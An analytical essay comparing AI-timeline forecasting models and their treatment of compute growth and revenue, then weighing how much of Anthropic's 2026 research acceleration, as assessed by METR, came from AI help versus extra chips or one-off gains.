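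In the formula, AI and people can also substitute for each other fairly easily across research tasks. If the tasks are instead strong complements, extra AI labour soon stops helping unless the share of tasks that are automated keeps rising. Similarly, in Davidson and colleagues' model, bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth as long as automation advances fast enough.

Delays matter most for the revenue loop. Forethought assumes that software doubles every three months, so it would double eight times while a company waited two years for a new data centre. Until the chips arrived, the left-hand column of the table would apply, and progress would slow down unless AI had automated at least 83% of research labour. Renting chips in existing data centres shortens the wait to between two and seven months, judging by Anthropic's contracts with SpaceXAI, but only while there are chips left to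 rent.

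## Forecasting models in which compute follows a set path

Some forecasters set an AI company's yearly compute in advance and use a model only to calculate how fast research goes with that compute. These models describe the research loop in detail but have no revenue loop, unlike *GATE* and the other models with responsive investment, in which AI's output pays for more chips.

The forecasters usually assume that compute growth will slow between 2028 and 2030. The main reason, given in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, is that data centres drawing more than a gigawatt usually take years to build, and major upgrades to chip factories take about two years. Meta's Hyperion site, due in late 2029 or 2030, will have taken four to five years.

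### The AI Futures Model

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the most detailed of these models and has three stages. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*.

| Stage | What AI learns to do | Milestone at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write code | Automated Coder, which can replace a company's whole coding staff |
| 2 | Choose and interpret experiments | Superhuman AI researcher, which has the judgement of the best human researcher and makes human researchers unnecessary |
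| 3 | Improve itself without human researchers | Superintelligence, which is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional |

The first two stages are partial automation, and the second milestone is full automation. The same equations apply throughout.

Compute enters as a path that the user can change. The model gives fixed percentages of it to training, experiments and running automated coders. Research then works as follows:

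1. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks. People move to the remaining tasks, which still limit the total because one kind of coding is a poor substitute for another.
2. A hundred times as much coding labour is worth only about as much as coders who work ten times as fast.
3. Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments the company can run. They are slight complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87.
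4. The model multiplies the number of experiments by research taste, which is how much the average experiment teaches. The median researcher has a taste of 1 and the best has 3.7.
5. The result improves software efficiency, with diminishing returns. Better software raises effective compute, and the cycle starts again.

Scarce chips therefore limit how much coding help can speed up research. The model's 90% interval for the speedup from unlimited coding labour is 2-fold to 201-fold, so this limit could be anywhere from very tight to almost irrelevant. Better research taste avoids the limit because it makes each experiment more valuable instead of adding more experiments. If an AI with the best researcher's taste replaced a median researcher, research would go 3.7 times as fast on the same chips.

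After full automation, better taste could keep progress accelerating without new chips if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. With median settings, if only taste were improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last. But in 38% of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

### How the forecasts moved during 2026

The first version measured AI progress by time horizon, METR's measure of the length of task AI can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. The group extrapolated the trend in time horizons and guessed what time horizon an Automated Coder would need. It then revised its forecasts several times. The table gives the median dates for an Automated Coder from two members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, after they adjusted the model's output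 by judgement.

| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo now thought time horizons doubled every 4 months rather than every 5.5, and Lifland settled on 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

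*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added two ways to estimate how far away an Automated Coder is, one based on how much AI speeds up coding and the other on revenue. Kokotajlo estimated that the current speed-up is 2x and that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months. He guessed that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20x. The gain would have to rise from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings or 21 months, so this simple version gives May 2028.

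Lifland's August forecast has a median of January 2030 for the arrival of an Automated Coder, with a 10% chance that it arrives after October 2070. Slower compute growth is one reason for the long tail. The AI Futures Project explains that compute and staff grow more slowly in the model's later years, so the dates in unfavourable simulations spread over many years.

These revisions reflect new evidence about what AI can do. In August, the model still used its compute path from December 2025, although Halstead had become more optimistic about investment since then. Anthropic's sales had grown 14-fold in the year to the first half of 2026, but none of the resulting chip orders changed the model's inputs.

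The largest revision came in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used the assessment to calculate that AI was progressing at 1.7 times the historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4% even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three. All the forecasters in the group now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

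The group got a new date from the old model by keeping only the simulations in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those simulations was February 2027. The date moved later when the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because this meant progress had to accelerate less sharply. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The group could not establish why the model had been wrong.

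Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's evidence covers only the automation of AI research. Automated researchers might not soon produce an AI that is better than experts at everything else, because doing so could require data that is slow to collect. He also thinks extra experiment compute probably drove some of the acceleration. If so, AI's contribution was smaller than 1.7-fold, and the group kept simulations in which the research loop is too strong. The model alone cannot test this explanation, because it fixes experiments' share of compute in advance.

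### Revenue in *AI 2027* and in the newer model

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its research during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their median dates were somewhat later. Revenue did not affect the pace of progress in the forecasting models behind the story. In the model of the period before superhuman coding, compute followed a set path and labour was the only input to software research. In the model of the period afterwards, compute did not grow.

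The compute forecast allocates a fifth of OpenBrain's compute to customers. In these models, customers use chips, but their spending does not fund new ones, so OpenBrain's research would go at the same speed if it earned ten times as much or nothing.

The assumption that no new chips are added made some sense for 2027, because the scenario goes from superhuman coding to superintelligence in less than a year, and new data centres take longer than that to build. The assumption makes less sense if the transition lasts several years. The AI Futures Model therefore lets compute grow after full automation, which makes very slow transitions less likely.

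With median settings, the older model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the newer one in December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference.

| Change in the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | About 2 years |
| Compute and staff grow more slowly | About 1 year |
| Experiment compute becomes an input to research | About 1 year |
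| Other settings | About 1 year |

At least half of the first delay comes from correcting mistakes in the older model. That model left out diminishing returns, so a constant uplift of 2 would have doubled the pace of software progress forever. It also had a bug that exaggerated the uplift in the years before superhuman coding. The second row is the group's closest test of slower compute growth, but it also changes staff growth.

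In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, and later raised the estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the transition to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Before counting any extra help from AI, they expected it to take longer because they thought growth in training compute and staff would slow.

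Since August 2026, the newer model has had an option to use revenue to gauge AI's abilities. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that the leading company's annualised revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess how much a company will be earning when it has an Automated Coder.

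In this version, revenue equals effective compute raised to a constant power (the elasticity), as in the first link of the revenue loop. The forecasters expect revenue to grow 5- to 7-fold a year. If it grows 6-fold while effective compute grows 12-fold, the elasticity is log 6 / log 12 = 0.72, close to the 0.64 from industry trends.

But the model leaves out the other links. If growth in effective compute, counted in doublings, fell by half, revenue growth would fall from 6-fold to about 2.4-fold a year. A real company would then order fewer chips, but in the model the chips arrive on the same dates as before. Kokotajlo likewise treats revenue as evidence of capable AI when he says that revenue growth of 4-fold or more in 2026 would shorten his forecast. He does not count the chips that the revenue pays for.

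### Kwa's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Changing just one of them, which sets whether longer time horizons become easier to reach, can move the date of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa considered this far too sensitive and in February 2026 wrote a model with eight parameters, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It treats coding and research judgement as one skill and has two equations:

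speed of software improvement = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

log(f / (1 − f)) = v × log(C × S / E)

L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, S is software efficiency, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of all research tasks.

In the first equation, people move to the tasks that AI cannot do, as in the Full Takeoff Model. At 99% automation, each of those tasks therefore gets a hundred times as many people as before. The automated tasks never slow the others down. The second equation gives an S-shaped curve, so each further multiplication of effective compute automates a roughly constant fraction of the remaining work, and automation approaches 100% but never reaches it.

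| Parameter | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 (f) | 25% to 50% |
| Slowness of automation (1/v) | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's share of the exponents, α / (α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Sum of the exponents, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Difficulty of further improvements (β) | 0.3 to 1 |
| Growth of the human staff | 2-fold a year until 2029, then 10% a year |
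| Growth of compute | 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then from 2-fold in 2030 down to 1.25-fold in 2058 |

Kwa describes the ranges as educated guesses based on other models and on asking around. The median simulation reaches 99% automation of AI research in late 2032 according to the note's summary, but in mid-2032 according to its list of results. By 2035, most simulations have at least 300 times as much research output as at the start.

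The starting growth rates largely determine this date. At the middle of each range, going from AI doing 37.5% of tasks to 99% takes about a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. Effective compute starts out growing 5 × 2.6 = 13-fold a year. At that constant pace, the increase would take 5.7 years and end in the autumn of 2031. The model's date is about a year later because slower growth in its inputs and diminishing returns slightly outweigh AI's help with research.

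Automating research tasks helps little because the exponent on labour is small. At the middle of the ranges, the exponent on labour (α) is 0.21 and the exponent on compute (ζ) is 0.69. AI that does 99% of the tasks multiplies labour by 100, but this makes research only 100^0.21 = 2.6 times as fast. Three years of compute growth at 2.6-fold a year make it (2.6^3)^0.69 = 7.2 times as fast. Kwa also finds in the simulations that growth in compute raises research output more than growth in labour does.

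The range for labour's share is well below Greenblatt's 0.55, which Kwa himself used in July to calculate the effect of Anthropic's merged code. Kwa reports that labour's share hardly changes the date of 99% automation, because labour and compute both grow quickly. Slower automation and a larger β delay that date most. But labour's share affects how much of the progress comes from each loop.

### Slower compute growth in Kwa's model

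Kwa's equations are simple enough to solve roughly by hand. The table shows when AI could do 99% of research tasks, using the middle of each range, first with Kwa's labour share and then with Greenblatt's.

| Change to the model | Labour share 0.235 | Labour share 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Early 2033 | Autumn 2032 |
| AI's help to researchers stays at its level of January 2026 | Late 2033 | Autumn 2034 |
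| Compute growth halves from January 2027 | 2038 | 2037 |

Halving compute growth delays 99% automation by four to six years. As before, halving means half as many doublings in the same time, so 2.6-fold growth becomes 1.6-fold. Freezing AI's help with research, so that the research loop gets no stronger, delays 99% automation by less than a year with Kwa's labour share and by about two years with Greenblatt's.

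The worked calculation with each loop switched off assumed that half of compute growth depends on growing revenue. On that assumption, the last row also shows what happens if revenue stalls from 2027. Kwa's model does not include the revenue loop, but over a period this long, that loop matters more to the model's results than the research loop does, because compute counts twice, in training and in experiments, while AI's help works only through labour. The result could be different if AI's research judgement became much better than people's, a possibility Kwa deliberately left out.

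Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone slows it on purpose. His example of hitting a wall includes growth in compute and staff slowing around 2030 while companies find nothing new to spend their resources on. In the table, slower compute growth alone is enough to delay them to 2036 or later, if the slowdown starts in 2027 and lasts.

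### Why task length might grow in proportion to compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, goes furthest in attributing AI progress to compute. From 2019 to 2025, AI's time horizon doubled about every seven months, while the compute that companies used for research and training also grew at a steady rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker argue in five steps that the growth in compute caused the growth in time horizon.

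1. AI's time horizon depends only on effective compute, A × C, where A is software efficiency and C is training compute.
2. Software efficiency improves at a speed proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is experiment compute. Neither people nor AI researchers appear in this formula.
3. Dividing by A gives a growth rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at the level where the top and bottom of this fraction grow equally fast. Any faster, and improvements would become harder to find more quickly than the extra experiments could make up for. Software growth is then λ/β times the growth of experiment compute.
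4. Let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon grows when effective compute rises by 1%. The time horizon then grows at γ × (growth of C + λ/β × growth of E).
5. If training and experiments keep constant shares of the total, both grow as fast as the total. The growth of the time horizon is therefore γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute.

Since both trends were steady, γ must also have been constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

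The paper's estimates are about 0.45 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β. If compute grows 4-fold a year, which is 2 doublings, the time horizon would double 0.454 × 1.95 × 2 = 1.77 times a year, or once every 6.8 months, which is close to the historical trend. If compute doubled only once a year, the time horizon would double every 13.6 months.

To test whether γ is constant, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the training methods are nearly the same and only the amount of compute differs. A single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in time horizon, and 95% once the researchers corrected for how efficiently the developers had used their compute. Extra compute seemed to add slightly less at the largest sizes, and the researchers do not consider two families decisive.

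More recent data fit the theory less well. The AI Futures Project estimated in early 2026 that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. If the growth rate of time horizons were strictly proportional to that of compute, shortening the doubling time from 7 months to 4 would require compute to grow about 11-fold a year instead of 4-fold. Training compute has grown only about 5-fold a year. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely reason for the faster doubling is that from 2024 onwards companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and learn from their scores. That gain would be temporary, because reinforcement learning's share of training compute cannot keep growing. Another possible reason is that AI was speeding up research, which this theory rules out.

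### The projected delays

The researchers used OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, as the press reported in September 2025. On that path, compute keeps growing at about its past rate until around 2028 and then slows.

| Tasks AI can do | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One week long, half of the time | 2 years |
| One month long, half of the time | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
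| One month long, 80% of the time | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because a larger share of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown. If each doubling of compute also adds less progress than the one before, the delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven.

These dates are based on a spending forecast made before the 2026 boom. By the end of that year, companies had signed much larger contracts for compute, so a slowdown might begin later than 2028. The relationship between a slowdown and the delay it causes would stay the same.

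The theory also rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI keeps improving its own software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. If experiment compute stops growing, the growth rate in the third step falls every time software gets better, even with a million AIs doing research. The researchers acknowledge this and limit their forecast to the period before any such singularity begins, so the forecast cannot be evidence that one is impossible.

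An appendix adds human researchers to the formula, with an exponent of 0.67 for labour and 0.33 for experiment compute. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth slows growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, so including researchers changes the result little.

Kwa's figures for Anthropic's merged code suggest that the labour uplift from AI was growing 3.2-fold a year in early 2026. If the uplift grew at that rate and compute had been growing 4-fold a year, halving compute growth would slow the growth of the time horizon by about a third. This assumes that the uplift would keep growing just as fast with fewer new chips. It probably wouldn't, because better models also depend on compute, so the true figure should be between a third and a half.

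### What the simplification costs

The forecasters have different reasons for fixing the compute path. The AI Futures Project leaves out the automation of chip research, chip factories and the wider economy because these take longer than software research. Its members correct for the omission by judgement. Lifland raised the chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%, mainly for this reason. In August, Halstead limited the time from an Automated Coder to AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, choosing the limit at random for each simulation from two years, five years, ten years or none. Kwa wanted a model that people could understand, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker wanted a simple relation between compute and time horizon.

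These corrections apply mostly to the years after AI has automated coding. Under partial automation, faster research already leads to better products, more sales and larger chip orders, but the models leave this out. In the hand calculation with Kwa's labour share, growing help from AI makes software about 2.8 times as good by the start of 2033 as it would be with constant help. With a revenue loop of strength 0.29, 1% better software eventually brings 0.41% more chips, so this gain would bring about 2.8^0.41 = 1.5 times as many chips, which would speed up research further.

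The forecasting models also leave out the effect of weak revenue on compute. If a company's sales stalled, it would order fewer chips, its experiments would grow more slowly and its next AI models would arrive later. In a forecasting model with a fixed compute path, the user has to notice the stall and enter a lower path by hand. A sensitivity test can do this, but it treats the slowdown in compute as external, when disappointing AI models might have caused it. Because the path is fixed, the simulations with the slowest AI progress assume as many chips as those with the fastest, which makes the range of forecast dates too narrow at both ends.

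The assumption that compute follows a set path matters more the further ahead a forecast looks. AI companies have already ordered most of the chips they will use in the next year or two, so the assumption is reasonable for a forecast that ends in 2027. For later dates, such as Kwa's 2032 or the compute paper's 2033, the companies have yet to earn or borrow much of the money for chips, and how many they can buy will depend on how good their models are by then.

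## What caused the acceleration of 2025 and 2026

The most direct evidence of how much AI was speeding up AI research in 2026 is the assessment that led the AI Futures Project to bring its dates forward. In it, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic withheld most of the supporting evidence, so outsiders can test these figures only against what the company has published.

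### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from mid-August to late October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's news report *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

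The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Recent pace relative to the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
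| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case 1.9 is the better measure of real progress.

Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the document's indicators. Both estimates rest on Anthropic's data, so they are not independent.

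Benchmarks are also becoming less useful for such comparisons. The best models now get nearly everything right on many of the tests Anthropic uses. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure in public models too.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR writes that it "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Readers can therefore examine the 1.9 figure but have to take the 80% largely on trust. Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities.

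The company had reason to prefer a high figure because it was about to sell shares, and investors like fast progress. But it also had reason to prefer a low one, because its chief executive called on the industry to slow down while METR was still at work (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

### Could larger training runs explain it?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It saw Anthropic's internal figures, but the public growth rates lead to the same conclusion. Suppose effective compute used to double 3.6 times a year, with 2.0 doublings from training compute and 1.6 from software. For training compute alone to double that pace, it would have to grow by 2.0 + 3.6 = 5.6 doublings, or 48-fold, every year. Even a 1.4-fold acceleration would require 11-fold annual growth. Anthropic's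 spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year.

These sums rule out sustained faster growth but not a single unusually large training run, and some observers think Claude Mythos Preview came from one. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, named for the size of the model's jump in the spring of 2026, cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier of models, larger than Anthropic's Opus models. If Anthropic used more compute than the trend predicts, progress might slow again once compute returns to trend. Todd considers four explanations for the jump: chance or catching up with competitors, a one-off increase in training compute, better general skills at working as an agent, and faster researchers.

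dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of forum comments, redrew METR's graph and found that it also fits a jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. The size of that jump can be estimated from the graph's recent trend of 29 points a year. The old trend was then about 29 / 1.9 = 15 points a year. If the jump came halfway through the year to October 2026, the year's progress divides roughly as follows:

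| Part of the year's progress | Points |
|---|---|
| Six months at the old pace | 7.6 |
| Six months at 1.63 times the old pace | 12.5 |
| The jump at Mythos Preview | 8.9 |
| Total | 29 |

The jump equals about seven months of progress at the old pace. It corresponds to 2.1 doublings of effective compute, if every 3.6 doublings add 15 points, so a training run about four times as large as the trend predicts could have produced all of it. That is a plausible size for a new tier of model, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how large the run was. One guess is 10^27 operations, which would put the run on the long-term trend.

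AI-accelerated research can explain only a small part of the jump. Anthropic developed Mythos Preview in late 2025 and early 2026, and the figures for merged code suggest a labour uplift of 1.2 to 1.6 times in the last quarter of 2025. By Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of that size would make overall progress 1.07 to 1.2 times as fast. This agrees with METR's view that causes other than AI mattered more in late 2025 than they do now.

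A jump also makes some of the other evidence ambiguous. Anthropic's staff merged much more code after they got Mythos Preview, but a larger model would have helped them write more code even if AI-assisted research had played no part in building it. Only later models can show whether the extra code sped up progress.

Those models are the main reason to think that the acceleration is more than a jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone fit a single step at Mythos Preview, with no change in pace before or after. The unreleased models that METR added to the graph do not fit that pattern, and they raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. On dprkay's reading, progress is still 1.63 times as fast as it was after taking out the jump, so most of the acceleration remains to be explained.

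### Gains that happen only once

AI progress has sped up this much before, with little help from AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. At the time, Anthropic's staff were still copying short snippets of code from chatbots. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with companies' growing use of reinforcement learning.

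METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so it already includes almost all of that faster progress. If both estimates are right, Anthropic's models were improving in 2026 at about 1.9 × 1.9 = 3.6 times the industry's pace of 2022 to 2024. The earlier acceleration cannot explain the later one, but it makes it more believable that the later one had a one-off cause.

Time horizons were growing about 10-fold a year, compared with about 3-fold before 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, attributes this acceleration to the expansion of reinforcement learning, as does Kokotajlo. Suppose a company raises reinforcement learning from 1% of its training compute to 50%. It then does 50 times as much reinforcement learning with the same total compute. But the share can at most double again, and after that reinforcement learning grows only as fast as the company's compute.

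The post predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. Anthropic's progress had not slowed by October 2026, which counts somewhat against the explanation, though a slowdown could still come in 2027. METR had data on reinforcement learning and the compute used for it, but because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders can't tell how METR separated the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of AI's help.

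In September, six weeks before METR's assessment came out, *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* by the futurist and novelist Naam (2026) made the case for doubting recursive self-improvement. Naam also tried to convert Mythos Preview's score to the public version of the index, which is a sensible check because a company may do better on benchmarks it chose itself than on an independent set.

In September it was reasonable to doubt that progress was accelerating. The public models showed one large jump that a bigger training run could explain, and Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026. METR's data on unreleased models have since weakened the case against an acceleration, but they are much weaker evidence that an explosion has begun. METR reports that AI cannot yet make very important contributions on its own to the central parts of model training,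 although researchers described "signs of life". Even a doubled pace of progress would fall back towards the old one if the uplift from AI stopped growing.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, took three steps to get from doubled progress to a labour uplift of about 10.

Software is only part of progress, so it has to speed up by more than the total:

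software speed-up = 1 + (overall speed-up − 1) / software's share of progress

To double the overall rate of progress, software has to improve 2.5 times as fast if it supplies two thirds of progress, or 3 times as fast if it supplies half. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3, because some of the acceleration may have other causes.

The second step, from software to labour, depends on labour's exponent. Cotra's is 0.5, and the table adds the ones that Greenblatt considers plausible.

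| Software speed-up | Uplift needed, labour exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.5 (Cotra) | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| 2.5 | 21 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 39 | 9.0 | 7.4 | 4.8 |

Cotra's last step raises the required uplift to about 10 to allow for diminishing returns. This is a guess, but Forethought's middle estimate of those returns gives a similar answer. After half a year of improving 2.5 times as fast, software is 1.2 doublings ahead of where it would have been, and the required uplift rises from 6.3 to 9.4. After a full year it would be 14.

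An uplift of 10 is a very strong claim. Cotra compares it to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, an effect that no amount of hiring could match. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, but they probably overestimated when they reported 4 in March. The evidence on individual researchers suggests an uplift of 2 to 3 in the middle of 2026, growing 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have reached 3 to 5 by October.

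So researchers seem to have less uplift than Cotra's calculation requires. This gap closes if the true acceleration was 1.4 instead of 2, because software would then have to improve only 1.6 times as fast, and an uplift of 2.4 is enough for that with Greenblatt's main exponent. The gap also closes if researchers had more chips to work with.

### Faster researchers with more chips

Tadepalli makes the second argument in a reply from late November. Cotra's calculation assumes experiment compute stays on its previous trend, but a company with faster researchers has good reason to give them more chips. If experiment compute grows in proportion to the uplift, the speed of software research does too, and an uplift of 2.5 is enough to double overall progress.

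| Overall pace | Software pace needed | Uplift needed, chips on their old path | Uplift needed, chips grow with the uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 1.9 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| 2.8 | 3.7 | 11 | 3.7 |

The table assumes that software supplies two thirds of progress and leaves out diminishing returns. Half a year of diminishing returns would raise the 2.4 in the last column to about 2.8, which is still close to the uplift researchers seem to have had.

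Tadepalli uses the exponents in Greenblatt's formula to estimate how much AI labour and compute each contributed to the acceleration. Counted in doublings, labour supplies 55% of their joint gain and compute 45%. By METR's guess, the two together account for 80% of the acceleration and other causes for the remaining 20%. AI labour's share of the total is therefore 44% (0.55 × 80%) and compute's is 36% (0.45 × 80%).

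This division depends on counting in doublings. If we measure the gain in speed directly, AI's share depends on whether its contribution is counted before or after that of the chips. If AI comes first, an uplift of 2.5 raises the speed of research from 1 to 1.66, and the chips then raise it to 2.5, so AI accounts for 0.66 of the 1.5 gained, or 44%. If the chips come first, they raise the speed to 1.51, and AI accounts for the remaining 66% of the gain. Applying these shares to METR's 80% attributes 35% of the acceleration to AI in the first case and 53% in the second. Tadepalli's 44% is a fair compromise between the two.

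METR's published findings are compatible with this account. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but experiment compute is separate. It also foresaw no serious shortage of experiment compute in the coming year, as would be the case if Anthropic could add more. According to Barlark, one researcher told METR that staff were "no longer bottlenecked on code", only on ideas and compute.

### When extra chips cost more

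This split assumes that extra chips cost no more than the first ones, which Tadepalli concedes is probably wrong. If the cost rises, the company stops buying sooner and AI's share of the credit goes up. Greenblatt's formula shows by how much, for an uplift of 2.5:

| Rise in the cost of an extra chip when experiment compute doubles | Experiment compute the company chooses | AI's share of the joint gain | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
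|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5-fold | 55% | 44% |
| 1.5-fold | 1.6-fold | 72% | 57% |
| 2-fold | 1.4-fold | 78% | 62% |
| 2.5-fold | 1.3-fold | 81% | 64% |

Tadepalli finds that AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost of extra chips rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling, which he treats as unlikely. The third column is consistent with this. But his main result, that AI's share is below half, is fragile, because AI's share of the whole acceleration passes 50% once a doubling makes extra chips 15% more expensive.

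Costs probably rose by more than that, given how much extra Anthropic paid for short-term contracts. Diminishing returns to the whole research effort have a similar effect. If Forethought's estimate of them is right, AI's share is again nearly 60%.

Tadepalli has a better argument based on relative costs. If companies spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes, the exponents should match their budgets. Epoch AI estimates that AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute, so labour's exponent would be below 0.55 and AI's share would be lower in every row. But this assumes that companies have found the best mix of staff and compute, and a company that expects to automate its research may be buying chips in advance for its future automated researchers.

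Anthropic may also have been slow to reallocate its compute. AI could be credited with 80% of the joint gain only if, after a full year, the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment, measured in doublings. Tadepalli would be "shocked" by that, since how to divide compute is among the most important decisions an AI company makes.

Anthropic's accounts show that its total compute expense grew 3.8-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the part that did not serve customers grew 5-fold. By a rough estimate, this shift gave research and training about 1.3 times as much compute as they would have had if their share had stayed the same. Total compute spending then rose from $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to roughly $10 billion in the third, whereas growth of fourfold a year would have brought it to only $7.9 billion. If all the excess went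 to research, research compute was about 1.7 times what it would have been at the earlier growth rate.

At an uplift of 2.5, the best adjustment is 2.5-fold, so Anthropic had made between 29% and 58% of the adjustment. On that basis, AI's own help accounts for about 54% to 65% of the acceleration, and experiment compute for 15% to 26%. These ranges are rougher than they look because the accounts mix experiments with final training runs, part of the third-quarter increase was higher prices, and the company may have moved chips from training to experiments without changing the total. Still, they suggest that Tadepalli's correction is in the right direction but too large.

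Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access to its internal data and to let them monitor measures such as compute allocation. Comparing the number of chips used for experiments in October 2025 and October 2026 would settle most of this disagreement.

### Which loop the extra chips belong to

Tadepalli's most charitable explanation for METR's 80% figure is that METR also credited AI for the extra chips, because the chips were worth having only once AI had made researchers faster. Whether to count them this way is an accounting choice, and either method is sensible, depending on the question.

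Take the simplest case, in which an uplift of 2.5 and 2.5 times the experiment compute make research 2.5 times as fast.

| What the company loses | Speed of research | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 | – |
| The extra chips | 1.66 | 56% |
| AI's help, with the chips still on experiments | 1.51 | 66% |
| AI's help, after the company has moved the chips back | 1.0 | 100% |

The company would have had none of this gain without the research loop, and at most half of it without the extra chips. The shares add up to more than 100% because the loops depend on each other, so the gain from the extra chips counts toward both.

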